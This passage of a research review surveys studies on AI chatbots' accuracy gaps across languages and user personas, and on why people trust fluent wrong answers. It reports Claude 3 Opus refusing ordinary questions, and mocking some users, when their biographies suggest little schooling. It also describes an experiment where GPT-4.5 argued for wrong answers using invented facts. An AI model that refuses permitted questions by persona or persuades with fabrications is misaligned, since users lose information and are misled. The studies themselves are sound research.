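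Something similar happened with questions about drugs approved in 2025, too late to be in the models' training data. Ghosh and colleagues instructed the models to refuse if they did not recognise the drug. The three commercial models refused at least 94% of the time in the low-resource languages, about as often as in the high-resource ones or more often. A general-purpose model may therefore make more mistakes in Somali yet still refuse at least as often when it lacks the information. But ordinary users rarely instruct a model to refuse, as this study did.

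### Voting questions in English and Spanish

Spanish has a vast amount of digital text, so one might expect chatbots to give false answers about as often in Spanish as in English. Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), whose work includes studying online information and elections, tested this in June 2026. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) collected 2,400 answers from the free versions of six current models, with web search switched on.

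Of these answers, 1,800 were replies to ordinary voters' questions about topics such as registration, identification and postal voting in ten US states. Analysts compared each answer with a key they had built from official sources. They counted an answer as incomplete if its main point was right but a voter who followed it could still run into trouble, such as missing a deadline or a required step.

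| Answers to voters' questions | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 71% | 55% |
| Outdated or inaccurate | 12% | 18% |
| Incomplete or unclear, approximately | 16% | 27% |

Outdated and inaccurate answers were 50% more common in Spanish than in English, but they account for only six points of the 16-point gap between the languages. Incomplete answers account for most of the rest. Under the analysts' definition, an incomplete answer can still lead someone to lose their vote, much as the asylum applicant could lose their case because of the missing deadline. Someone who reads only the Spanish answer can't know what the English version would have added.

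All six models did worse in Spanish than in English. The share of accurate and complete answers fell from 89% to 82% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from 64% to 40% for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, and from 61% to 38% for Meta's Muse Spark. Muse Spark also gave the wrong date for Election Day in two English answers. Max Read, one of the study's authors, told NBC News that the chatbots supplied information "in an overconfident way" (reproduced in ISD, 2026), but the study did not measure how confident the answers sounded.

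The remaining 600 answers were to leading questions based on false or disputed claims, such as claims of fraud in postal voting. The models rejected false claims at similarly high rates in English and Spanish, which suggests that well-known falsehoods are easier to handle in a second language than the details of a state's voting rules.

Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* also found more inaccuracy in Spanish when it tested five models before the 2024 election. It put the same 25 questions to each model in both languages, and 52% of the Spanish answers contained inaccurate information, compared with 43% of the English ones. The two studies used different questions and standards, so the lower rates in 2026 do not by themselves prove that the answers improved.

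Chatbots can also do worse in English than in some other languages. The Social Science Research Council describes an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which chatbots failed on 43% of questions about the news in English, 39% in Italian and 34% in French. They did worst in Russian, at 55%, and Chinese, at 51%, although both languages have plenty of digital text. NewsGuard blamed the chatbots' reliance on low-quality sources and state-controlled narratives, so the kind of text available in a language can matter as well as the amount.

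### Other explanations for the gaps

A model can score lower in one language or for one region because the questions are harder, especially when the two tests share no questions, as with the African and American medical exams. Most of the African questions had five possible answers, while the American ones had four. Random guessing would get 20% of five-option questions right and 25% of four-option ones. If a model guessed on a quarter of the questions, the extra option would lower its score by little more than one point, so it cannot explain all of GPT-4o's nine-point gap.

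Familiarity with the test is harder to rule out as a cause of the gap. The American questions had been public for years, while the African ones were new, so some models may have been trained on the American questions or discussions of them. Part of the gap would then reflect memorisation of the exam rather than better knowledge of American medicine.

Tests in several languages have another weakness, which is that the questions may be unclear in some of them. Ghosh and colleagues used GPT-4o to write questions in each language from professionally translated health information, and native speakers checked a sample. Any unclear Somali questions that remained would lower the scores of good and bad models alike. On the nonsense questions, models of very different ability all did about 13 or 14 points worse in Somali than in English. Unclear questions may partly explain why the gap was so similar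 across models, but the similarity does not prove that the questions were faulty.

The election study is stronger on this point. A state's deadline is the same in both languages, so the researchers could mark answers in both against the same key. They also took the 25 questions with the largest differences between English and Spanish and reread all 300 answers to check that they had marked both languages equally strictly. The study has three main weaknesses. The researchers asked each question only once in each language, although a model can answer differently the next time. They deliberately chose states with recent changes or disputes, so the rates may be too high for the country as a whole. They also collected most answers through developer interfaces, which may lack safeguards built into the consumer apps.

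Region and language are also only rough measures of marginalisation. Icelandic had the worst results in its test, but Iceland is a rich country where most people can ask their question in English instead. A Somali-speaking refugee who knows no English can't do that. In the list test, models did well on South America and badly on Asia, which does not match any simple ranking of regions by wealth or power. Regional averages also combine people in very different positions, such as a government minister and a landless farmer in the same country.

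The tests of factual accuracy described above sort their results by place, language or subject. They do not compare answers about women with answers about men, or answers about Indigenous peoples, ethnic minorities or LGBTQ people with answers about other people in the same place. A model could therefore score well on North America and still give poor answers about a particular First Nation.

In 2024 the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US policy organisation, tested five chatbots with questions about voting with a disability and found that a quarter of the answers could discourage or prevent someone from voting. The test had no similar questions for voters without a disability, so it does not show that disabled voters get worse answers than others.

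### Whether better models close the gap

Whether a gap between groups is closing can depend on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. The gap in points is how many more failures one group gets per hundred questions than another, and the ratio is how many times higher its failure rate is. Halving every group's failure rate would halve the gap in points but leave the ratio unchanged.

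The table compares a weaker and a stronger model from each of five tests. "Failure" means whatever each test counted as a failure, including "unclear" labels in the fact-checking experiment and incomplete answers in the election study.

| Comparison | Researchers | Model | Failure rates | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and African medical questions | Olatunji and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 42.5%, 43.7% | 1.2 | 1.0 |
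| | | GPT-4o | 11.9%, 20.7% | 8.9 | 1.7 |
| Claims from North and South | Coelho and colleagues | GPT-4o | 25.3%, 44.7% | 19.3 | 1.8 |
| | | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.0%, 22.3% | 14.3 | 2.8 |
| Nonsense health questions in English and Somali | Ghosh and colleagues | Qwen-2-1.5B | 32.8%, 46.7% | 13.9 | 1.4 |
| | | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8.2%, 21.3% | 13.1 | 2.6 |
| Questions on a passage in English and Icelandic | Thoresen and Smart | Qwen3-0.6B | 7%, 60% | 53 | 8.6 |
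| | | Cogito 70B | 3%, 19% | 16 | 6.3 |
| Voting questions in English and Spanish | de la Fuente and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36%, 60% | 24 | 1.7 |
| | | GPT-5.5 | 10.7%, 18.0% | 7.3 | 1.7 |

The stronger model failed less often on both sides of every comparison. Somali speakers, for instance, would get less than half as many bad answers from Gemini 1.5 Flash as from the small Qwen model. The gap between the two sides shrank in three tests, barely changed in the Somali one and grew in the medical one, where GPT-4's gap of 4.2 points fell between those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

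The ratio rose in three of the five tests and stayed the same in the election study. It fell only for Icelandic, and not steadily, since Cogito 32B had the highest ratio of the five models, about 18 to 1. English failures were so rare in that test that a difference of one percentage point could double or halve the ratio.

So in these tests, general progress has improved answers for everyone but has not reliably made them more equal. Failures on well-documented subjects and in widely used languages often fell by at least as large a proportion as failures on other subjects and in other languages. All five tests predate the models that the leading companies released in autumn 2026, which may have changed the size of the gaps.

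Which model people use can also matter more than which language they use. In the election study, GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 82% of the time in Spanish, while four of the other five models did so less than 70% of the time even in English.

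## How answers change with who seems to be asking

A model can answer the same question differently, even in the same language, when something in the conversation suggests who is asking. A name, a dialect, a short biography or an earlier exchange can act as a persona cue. Some adjustment is useful, since a child and a surgeon need different explanations of a heart attack. But the facts may change along with the style, or the model may withhold them from some people.

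### Short biographies before ordinary questions

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions. They used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B. The AI conference AAAI published the paper in March 2026, when all three models were about two years old or older.

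The main experiment used biographies of four kinds of user. Sharon Williams was a neuroscientist with a Harvard doctorate, and Anika Patel was an astrophysicist from Mumbai who wrote imperfect English. Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, and Alexei, from a Russian village, both had little schooling, and Alexei also wrote halting English. On TruthfulQA, all three models got significantly fewer questions right for the less educated users and for the non-native speakers than with no biography. Accuracy fell most for users like Alexei, who had both traits. On SciQ, the effect was clear for Claude, weak for Llama and not statistically significant for GPT-4.

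These four biographies differ in hobbies and writing style as well as schooling. A follow-up experiment therefore used pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and very similar wording, changing only the level of education. The table shows the percentage of questions each model got right.

| Model and test | No biography | US, high education | Iran, high education | US, low education | Iran, low education |
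|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3-8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3-8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |

Only Claude showed the pattern described in the paper's title. It lost a few points for the less educated American and 26 points on SciQ for the less educated Iranian. GPT-4 showed no significant differences. Llama lost between 12 and 23 points on SciQ whichever biography it received, and did almost as badly for the educated American as for the less educated Iranian, but its scores on TruthfulQA went up. Having any biography in the prompt seems to have affected Llama more than whose biography it was.

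Nationality alone also made essentially no significant difference to how GPT-4 and Llama performed. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested this with biographies of highly educated men and women from the United States, Iran and China, which they adapted from the online biographies of real PhD students. Claude scored lower on TruthfulQA for the Iranian users (72% to 76%) than with no biography (78%), but higher for the Chinese users (81% to 82%).

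### Refusals and condescension

In these accuracy scores, too, a refusal counted as a wrong answer. Claude refused 3.6% of questions with no biography, 3.0% from less educated Americans and 3.8% from highly educated foreigners, but 10.9% from less educated foreigners. Being less educated or foreign made little difference alone, but the combination tripled the refusal rate. GPT-4 and Llama refused less than 2% of questions from every group.

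Refusals may explain more than half of Claude's lost accuracy. The paper gives Claude's exact scores for five less educated foreign users. Across the two tests, these average about 11 points below its score with no biography. The refusal rate for this kind of user was about 7 points higher, so wrong answers would account for the remaining 4 points or so.

GPT-4 almost never refused to answer, so nearly all of its lost accuracy came from wrong answers. With a different set of biographies for less educated users from the three countries, its error rate on SciQ rose from about 4% to between 6% and 7%. That is an increase of only two to three percentage points, but it means roughly 50% to 75% more errors. The increase appeared for American users as well as foreign ones, but not with the paired biographies in the table, so it depended on how the researchers wrote the biographies.

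Some of the refusals withheld basic information about health. When a biography like Alexei's accompanied a question about the usual timing of ovulation, Claude replied that the subject had nothing to do with fishing, cars or folk music and suggested a doctor. It answered the same question correctly for other users. Claude also refused to answer some questions about nuclear power, drugs, Judaism and the attacks of 11 September 2001 for less educated users from Iran or Russia.

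Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged the tone of the refusals themselves, and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users and less than 1% of those to highly educated users. One reply explained in broken English that people "in my village" did not worry about investing. Another said, in an exaggerated rural dialect, that "us country folk" did not know about biology. In both, Claude wrote as though it were the person in the biography. It may have confused roles rather than shown contempt, but a user who asked a serious question would still have received a caricature of themselves.

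### Why a biography might change the answer

The paper suggests several causes but does not test them. One is prejudice in the training text. Studies have found that native English speakers tend to judge non-native speakers less intelligent and less trustworthy, and a model could learn the same association. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reviews evidence that the filters developers use to clean training text remove a disproportionate amount of African American English. The dialect appears in as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets.

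A shortage of text could explain why a model handles a dialect badly, but not why Claude withheld from one user a fact that it gave to another. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) found that stating the user's identity left Llama 3.3 70B's knowledge intact, so the problem seems to arise while the model generates its answer.

The second suggested cause is post-training, when people rate a model's answers. Raters who know little about a subject may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe. A model could then learn to give users who seem uneducated the answer they probably expect. In a 2022 experiment by Ethan Perez and colleagues, which the paper cites, models endorsed more misconceptions when the user seemed less educated.

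If this were the main cause, the losses would be largest on questions built around popular misconceptions. GPT-4 and Llama partly fit that prediction, since their losses for less educated users were significant on the TruthfulQA questions designed to exploit models' weaknesses but not on the others. Claude did about equally badly on both kinds, and its largest loss was on science exam questions, which are not built around misconceptions.

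Claude's refusals suggest a third cause, that post-training taught it to avoid misleading people who might not understand the answer. In one reply, it wrote that the terminology seemed outside the user's "life experiences" and that it did not want to mislead them by guessing. But a model's stated reason is weak evidence of what produced its answer, and nobody has tested this explanation by training models that differ only in whether the suspected ratings were used.

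A simpler explanation is that irrelevant personal details distract the model. *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with one-line descriptions of users, mostly about an occupation or interest. A model that could name the inventor of the hovercraft did not do so when the user was described as "a professional swimmer from Colombia", because the question did not seem related to swimming. The researchers examined 2,000 cases in which an unrelated description changed whether the answer was right. In 868 of them the model claimed not to know something, and in 565 it remarked on the mismatch between the question and the user. In 35 it took on the user's identity, much as Claude did with Alexei's village.

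Distraction can explain Llama's losses with every biography, including the educated American's, but it cannot fully explain Claude's much larger losses with the less educated Iranian, because the paired biographies contained the same irrelevant hobbies.

### Newer models and other kinds of profile

Akpinar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of factual questions and found that the newer models' scores usually changed less. An unrelated description cut Claude 3 Sonnet's score on general trivia from 87.6% to 60.0%, while the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell only from 92.8% to 92.3%. The newer model also lost accuracy on biomedical research questions, falling from 53.2% to 44.1%, but the older one fell further, from 40.2% to 18.1%. All these runs included an instruction to answer objectively, which had reduced the effect in a preliminary test.

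Some of the user descriptions are closer to the traits in the earlier study. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 48.5% of expert science questions right for users with a basic reading level and 53.8% for advanced readers, but its two scores on trivia were almost equal. A basic reader in this experiment could be a child, so the result does not transfer directly to adults with little schooling. Higher status did not always help, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better on a set of short factual questions for users such as high school students than for senior experts.

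Claude 3 Sonnet also did worse for people who seemed unlikely to check its answers. It got 78.3% of the trivia questions right for sceptical users and 49.4% for credulous ones, whom it often lectured about critical thinking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored above 91% for both groups and lectured much less.

Stored profiles can have a similar effect on tasks that require judgement. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a profile of the user and then a test about other people's emotions. One question, for example, asked what a man most likely feels when he gets an unexpected promotion. Human annotators had removed questions whose answer might depend on the user's background. The profiles significantly changed the results of 11 models, usually for the worse.

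Fang and colleagues wrote two versions of each profile, one with wealth and useful connections and one with financial and social barriers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.9% with no profile, 80.1% with the advantaged version and 77.4% with the disadvantaged one, so most of the drop came from having a profile at all. DeepSeek-R1 scored 84.9%, 81.6% and 76.6%, with the larger drop between the advantaged and disadvantaged versions. Six models did significantly better for advantaged users, while one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, did better for disadvantaged ones. The scores measure how well models judge emotions, not whether they state false facts, so they show only that irrelevant information about a user can affect a model's reasoning.

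*ConsistencyAI* (Banyas, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested more recent models, but measured how similar their answers were, not whether they were true. The study asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, such as vaccines and housing costs, on behalf of 100 fictional Americans, and compared the meaning of the answers. It also asked each model the same question 100 times for the same person, to see how much the answers varied anyway. In 20 of the 25 models, answers to different people were less alike than repeated answers to one person. This comparison is rough, because the repeated question covered only one topic.

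Answers can contain different facts and all be true. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, gave users under 21 simpler answers about border security, comparing border documents to a library card. Banyas and colleagues compared the names of organisations and other entities in the answers, and found that these varied more between people than within the control for only 14 of the 25 models. Much of the change may therefore have been in emphasis.

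*Robust or Suggestible?* (2025), a study of drug safety, found the opposite of the 2024 pattern. ChatGPT-4o was less accurate at predicting harmful drug reactions for highly educated users, and a specialised medical model did better for people with less education or unstable housing than for postgraduates. Later work thus supports the claim that personal details can change an answer, but not that less educated people always get the worse one.

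### Cues in ordinary conversation

People rarely describe their schooling before asking a science question. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of conveying a user's age, gender or race to seven models. They tested 24 combinations of a trait and a task, and found significant differences between groups in 20 of them when the user stated the trait outright. They found such differences in nine combinations when they used real earlier conversations, and in only one when they put a name in the system prompt (the background instructions to a model). They warn that explicit statements may exaggerate how much models treat people differently in practice.

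In one task that did have right answers, the models had to say whether medical claims from news articles and blogs were true. For some cues, their accuracy was more than five percentage points lower for non-binary users than for men. Some of the differences may therefore affect whether a marginalised user receives a correct answer, although this experiment did not vary education or command of English.

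A language model's answers can vary with who the user is, even when the user doesn't say. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) added a question to the end of each of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots. The questions concerned medical care, legal rights, state benefits, politics and salaries, and the right answer did not depend on who asked. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B were more likely to say "yes" to some groups than to others. In some areas, answers to more than half the questions differed significantly between Black and white users. Both models were also less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they qualified for benefits.

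Those results sound larger than they are. With thousands of conversations, a shift in the probability of "yes" from, say, 80% to 81% can be statistically significant even though nearly every user would get the same answer. Kearney and colleagues also chose the medical and legal questions on which the models were least certain. They measured whether answers were consistent, not whether they were correct.

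*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) repeated much of the 2024 experiment with newer models and recorded the answers themselves. Even where groups differed significantly, the answer changed for fewer than one question in 50 on average, and for at most two in 50. Differences by education and command of English, two of the traits in the 2024 study, were among the smallest.

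The subject of the earlier conversation mattered more. People who had been discussing a job search got lower salary recommendations, and those who had been discussing pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor. Users in Europe and the Americas talked about pets more often, which helps explain why the models recommended a doctor to them more often than to others with the same symptoms. A group can therefore get different advice even when the model has no information about who belongs to it.

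The participants in these conversations came from data-labelling platforms, so they probably include few people who struggle to read or write English. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested the effect of fluency more directly, using 190,911 variants of real requests for help with writing. The 34 models tested gave noticeably worse responses to the least fluent prompts than to the most fluent ones. This shows that imperfect English can lower the quality of help, and is better evidence than a caricature like Alexei's biography, but it concerns writing tasks rather than facts.

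Racial cues give less consistent results. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice to three models, including GPT-5.2. Names and earlier conversations produced little or no average difference between Black and white users. Dialect and explicit labels produced larger differences, but in eight of the nine model-task combinations, at least two cues produced differences in opposite directions. In the two models that Haq and Saldías tested, a stated Black identity increased refusals, while African American English reduced them and exposed users to harsher content.

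### What carries over to assistants with memory

An assistant with memory stores details from earlier conversations and uses them in later ones, which can turn a faint cue into an explicit one. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that Kimi K2.6, a leading open model, guessed users' education from a conversation no better than chance, though it did somewhat better on their command of English. A saved note that the user left school at twelve removes the need to guess. In tests by Tonneau and colleagues, GPT-5.2 recognised Black users from an explicit note 99.3% of the time and from an earlier conversation less than 2% of the time.

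Recognising a trait does not always lead to worse advice. When GPT-5.2 inferred that a user was Black rather than white, its medical and legal answers did not differ significantly, and it recommended salaries about $1,200 higher. But *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) found that profiles and stored history can skew factual answers towards what fits the user, even when the model has the relevant knowledge. It notes that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all now have such memory features. Its warning is about personalisation in general, not a greater loss of accuracy for marginalised users.

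Models still refuse some requests that come with a user biography. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 declined 17.9% of such requests on political topics, and GPT-6 Luna declined 2.4%. These overall rates show how much two current models can differ, but they do not show that the biographies caused the refusals. Models are also more likely to refuse political requests than science questions.

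The 11% refusal rate and the mockery in the 2024 study come from Claude 3 Opus and are poor estimates for any assistant in use today. None of the later experiments repeated the full set of biographies on the leading models of late 2026. Tests on newer models still show that irrelevant personal details can make a model withhold or change a fact, though the effects are usually smaller. The measured differences in factual advice are small for users whose background appears only in the way they write. The risk is probably greater for people whose assistant has stored an explicit description of them, but its size is unknown because measuring it would require comparing the accuracy of real assistants for real users with different levels of education and English.

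## Why readers take fluent answers for expertise

A false answer usually misleads the person who asked only if they believe it, and b in the formula for expected harm is the chance that they do. In several experiments that have measured this chance since 2024, people accepted wrong answers from language models about half the time or more. There is much less evidence on whether marginalised people are easier to convince.

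### How people judge a source they cannot check

People who ask about an unfamiliar subject can't judge the answer by its content, so they look for signs that the source knows the subject. Unsure speakers tend to hesitate, correct themselves or say "I think", while knowledgeable ones can usually give details and reasons.

These signs are much less useful with a language model, which can write just as fluently when it is wrong. Norman and colleagues call well-formed language a "credibility hack", because people often rely on quick, low-effort judgements, even when the stakes are high. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* describes earlier research in which people were largely sensitive to the consistency of a model's answers, but less so to their correctness.

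People recognise some of these signals more easily than others. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), 34 participants compared manipulative chatbot replies with neutral ones. They noticed an overconfident tone, but often took flattery and wordiness for ordinary politeness or helpfulness, especially when they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgement. The comparison probably made the signals easier to spot than they are in ordinary use, where people see only one reply.

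Psychologists have also argued that beliefs formed this way may be hard to correct. From early childhood, people learn more readily from someone who seems confident and knowledgeable. They are most open to new information when they are uncertain, which is often when they turn to a chatbot. Once they have an answer, they become less curious and give later evidence, including corrections, less weight. Repeating a false claim further strengthens their belief in it, even when it contradicts something they already knew.

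This argument dates from 2023, when chatbots rarely expressed doubt, and much of it rests on research about how people learn from other people. Some current models decline to answer much more often. According to the argument, false output affects marginalised people most because of the claims it contains about them, not because they are more easily persuaded.

### What an explanation adds

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well readers can tell right answers from wrong ones. In the study, 301 native English speakers in the United States each read 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

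Participants who saw the models' ordinary explanations rated a random right answer above a random wrong one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence, the probability they assigned to their own answers, was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. It therefore contained information about likely errors that readers could not get from the explanations.

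Participants also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. On multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5, their estimates differed from its real accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average, and most of the error was overestimation. The choice of questions may explain part of the overestimation. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% right. People used to better results on everyday questions would have guessed too high even if the models' prose had no effect on them.

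A further experiment isolated the effect of length. Some participants saw answers with a long explanation, typically 115 words for GPT-3.5, while others saw answers with a short one of about 34 words or only a statement of how sure the model was. People trusted answers with long explanations most and answers with no explanation least. But the long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They rated the right answer higher in 54% of pairs with a long explanation and 57% with none, which is not a meaningful difference.

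Expressions of doubt lowered readers' confidence in the model's answers, "I am not sure" more than "I am somewhat sure". When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers estimated more accurately whether its answers were right. Their own answers did not improve, because most did not know enough to replace a wrong answer with a right one. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39% of the same cases.

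Steyvers and colleagues suggest that post-training may contribute to the persuasive style, because the people who rate a model's answers tend to prefer long, detailed ones. Their study did not test this explanation.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) concludes that explanations make people accept a model's answers whether or not they are right. The experiment had 125 participants, all high school graduates, split evenly across five conditions. Each judged eight answers to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

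One group saw only the answer. The others also saw an explanation arguing that it was right, the model's full written reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, or arguments for and against the answer. "False trust" in the table is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
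| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

These results only partly support the paper's conclusion. False trust was highest when people saw no explanation, a result the paper mentions in a footnote and attributes to participants' limited knowledge. Full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so it seems to have given readers some useful information. The one-sided explanation did raise acceptance of wrong answers, but by only four points, compared with 14 for right ones.

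The experiment was also small, with only about a hundred judgements of wrong answers in each group. The gap between 54.2% with no explanation and 46.9% with arguments on both sides comes to about seven judgements, which could easily arise by chance. The paper's main text reports no significance tests.

The false trust figures also depend on the decision to make half the answers wrong. If the model had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, false trust would have been about 9% with no explanation and 7% with arguments on both sides. The acceptance rate for wrong answers is closer to b, and it was around half in every condition.

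Knowing how to solve the problem mattered more than any of the explanations. Among people who saw only the answer, those who said they knew the solution judged the answer correctly 80% of the time, compared with 47% for those who said they could not solve the problem. The difference is large, although these subgroups were even smaller.

### Learning that a source is unreliable

Someone who can't judge a single answer might still learn from experience which sources to distrust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments. Participants answered two-option questions, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, which was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments. The researchers told the adviser which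 answer to argue for and allowed it to invent facts.

In the third experiment, the adviser argued for the right answer in all or none of the first four conversations. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others received no feedback. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued for a wrong answer, on a question the participant had originally answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%. Some participants had no conversation and saw only a one-line message naming the supposedly correct answer. The table shows how many people gave up their correct answer.

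| Feedback | Earlier advice | Persuaded by conversation | Persuaded by one-line message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Always right | 67% | 25% |
| Yes | Always wrong | 21% | 6% |
| No | Always right | 38% | 19% |
| No | Always wrong | 48% | 16% |

When people were told which answers were right, they learned to resist an adviser that had been wrong four times. Without that feedback, 48% still followed that adviser, compared with 38% for the one that had been right. This difference was not statistically significant, so the result suggests that the adviser's record made little difference without feedback, rather than that people prefer bad advice.

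After seeing the adviser proved right four times, 67% of participants gave up a correct answer because of its wrong advice. This gives some experimental support to the argument that a model that is nearly always right can be more dangerous when it errs.

A conversation with the adviser persuaded 42% of people overall, and the one-line message persuaded 17%. Both named the same wrong answer, so most of the difference probably came from the adviser's arguments and manner. However, the instructions described the short message as a hint from "an experimental AI assistant", which may have made some people less willing to follow it.

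People adopted the adviser's answer far more often when they were unsure of their own. In the second experiment, participants received no feedback, and the last question was one they had little confidence about. Between 88% and 90% switched to the adviser's answer, whether its earlier advice had been always right, always wrong or mixed, compared with roughly 40% expected by chance. The adviser was no more persuasive when its answer was true.

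Across the four experiments, true answers were more persuasive than false ones only when people were already confident. The estimated advantage was about one percentage point for people who had been 50% confident and 17 points for those who had been 90% confident. It came mostly from people who were already right and kept their answers. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

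Participants sometimes followed an adviser even after noticing that it was unreliable. In the first experiment, where everyone received feedback, they rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 on average. Yet 61% still adopted its answer in the final conversation, on a question they were unsure about.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. After the conversation, people agreed with the model's assigned answer 83% of the time and with the human advisers' assigned answer 65% of the time. But the human advisers were other participants recruited online, not experts in the subject, and they often had to defend an answer they thought was wrong. The model's messages were also about four times as long. Participants did not know in advance whether their adviser was human, although 94% of those who talked to the model guessed correctly that it was an AI. The model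 therefore argued more persuasively than untrained strangers, who are a weaker comparison than doctors or lawyers would be.

The human advisers were less persuasive when they had to argue for something false. On the last question, they persuaded 65% of people of a true answer and 33% of a false one, while the model persuaded 78% and 63%. The model's smaller gap might mean that people detect false claims more easily when a person makes them, but the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant.

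These experiments probably exaggerate how often people believe an ordinary chatbot's mistakes. The models had instructions to persuade, and in the last conversation they always disagreed with the participant. Participants earned no money for being right, so they had little reason to resist. But a model may present an accidental mistake just as convincingly.

Jones and colleagues measured beliefs immediately after each conversation, so they could not test whether false beliefs last. They mention earlier research in which talking to a language model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, so language models can sometimes help correct firm beliefs.

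### Confidence in different languages

People read expressions of confidence differently in different languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 speakers each of French, German and Japanese, all of whom also spoke English. Participants saw difficult geography questions with the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer. They never saw the answer itself, so only the wording could influence them.

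Participants relied on strongly confident replies 79% of the time in Japanese, 66% in English, 62% in German and 55% in French. The same people also relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers hedge more often out of convention, so they may take "I think" less seriously as a warning. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, but the extra hedges protected readers less than an English speaker might expect.

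The researchers then multiplied the reliance rate by the share of GPT-4o's confidently worded answers that were wrong. This product is similar to the e × b term in the formula for harm.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Reliance on confident wording | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Both together | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

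The combined risk from errors and reliance was nearly 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English, because errors were about 1.3 times as common and reliance was about 1.2 times as high. In French, lower reliance partly offset the higher error rate. The combined figures are estimates because the error and reliance rates come from different sets of questions.

Japanese, French and German all have plenty of digital text, and none of these results concerns a marginalised language community. The results do show that b can vary with language even for the same person. Rathi and colleagues expect overreliance in low-resource languages too, but did not measure it there.

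### Whether some groups are easier to persuade

The studies reviewed here do not establish that marginalised readers believe false answers more often than other readers do. Jones and colleagues studied undergraduates at one American university and online workers whose first language was English. Steyvers and colleagues also limited their sample to native English speakers in the United States. Neither they nor Palod and colleagues report comparing readers by race, disability, migration status or class.

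These experiments were also too small to detect moderate differences between groups. If one group accepts a wrong answer 50% of the time and another 60%, and each person makes one judgement, researchers need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The third experiment by Jones and colleagues had between 39 and 61 people in each combination of conditions.

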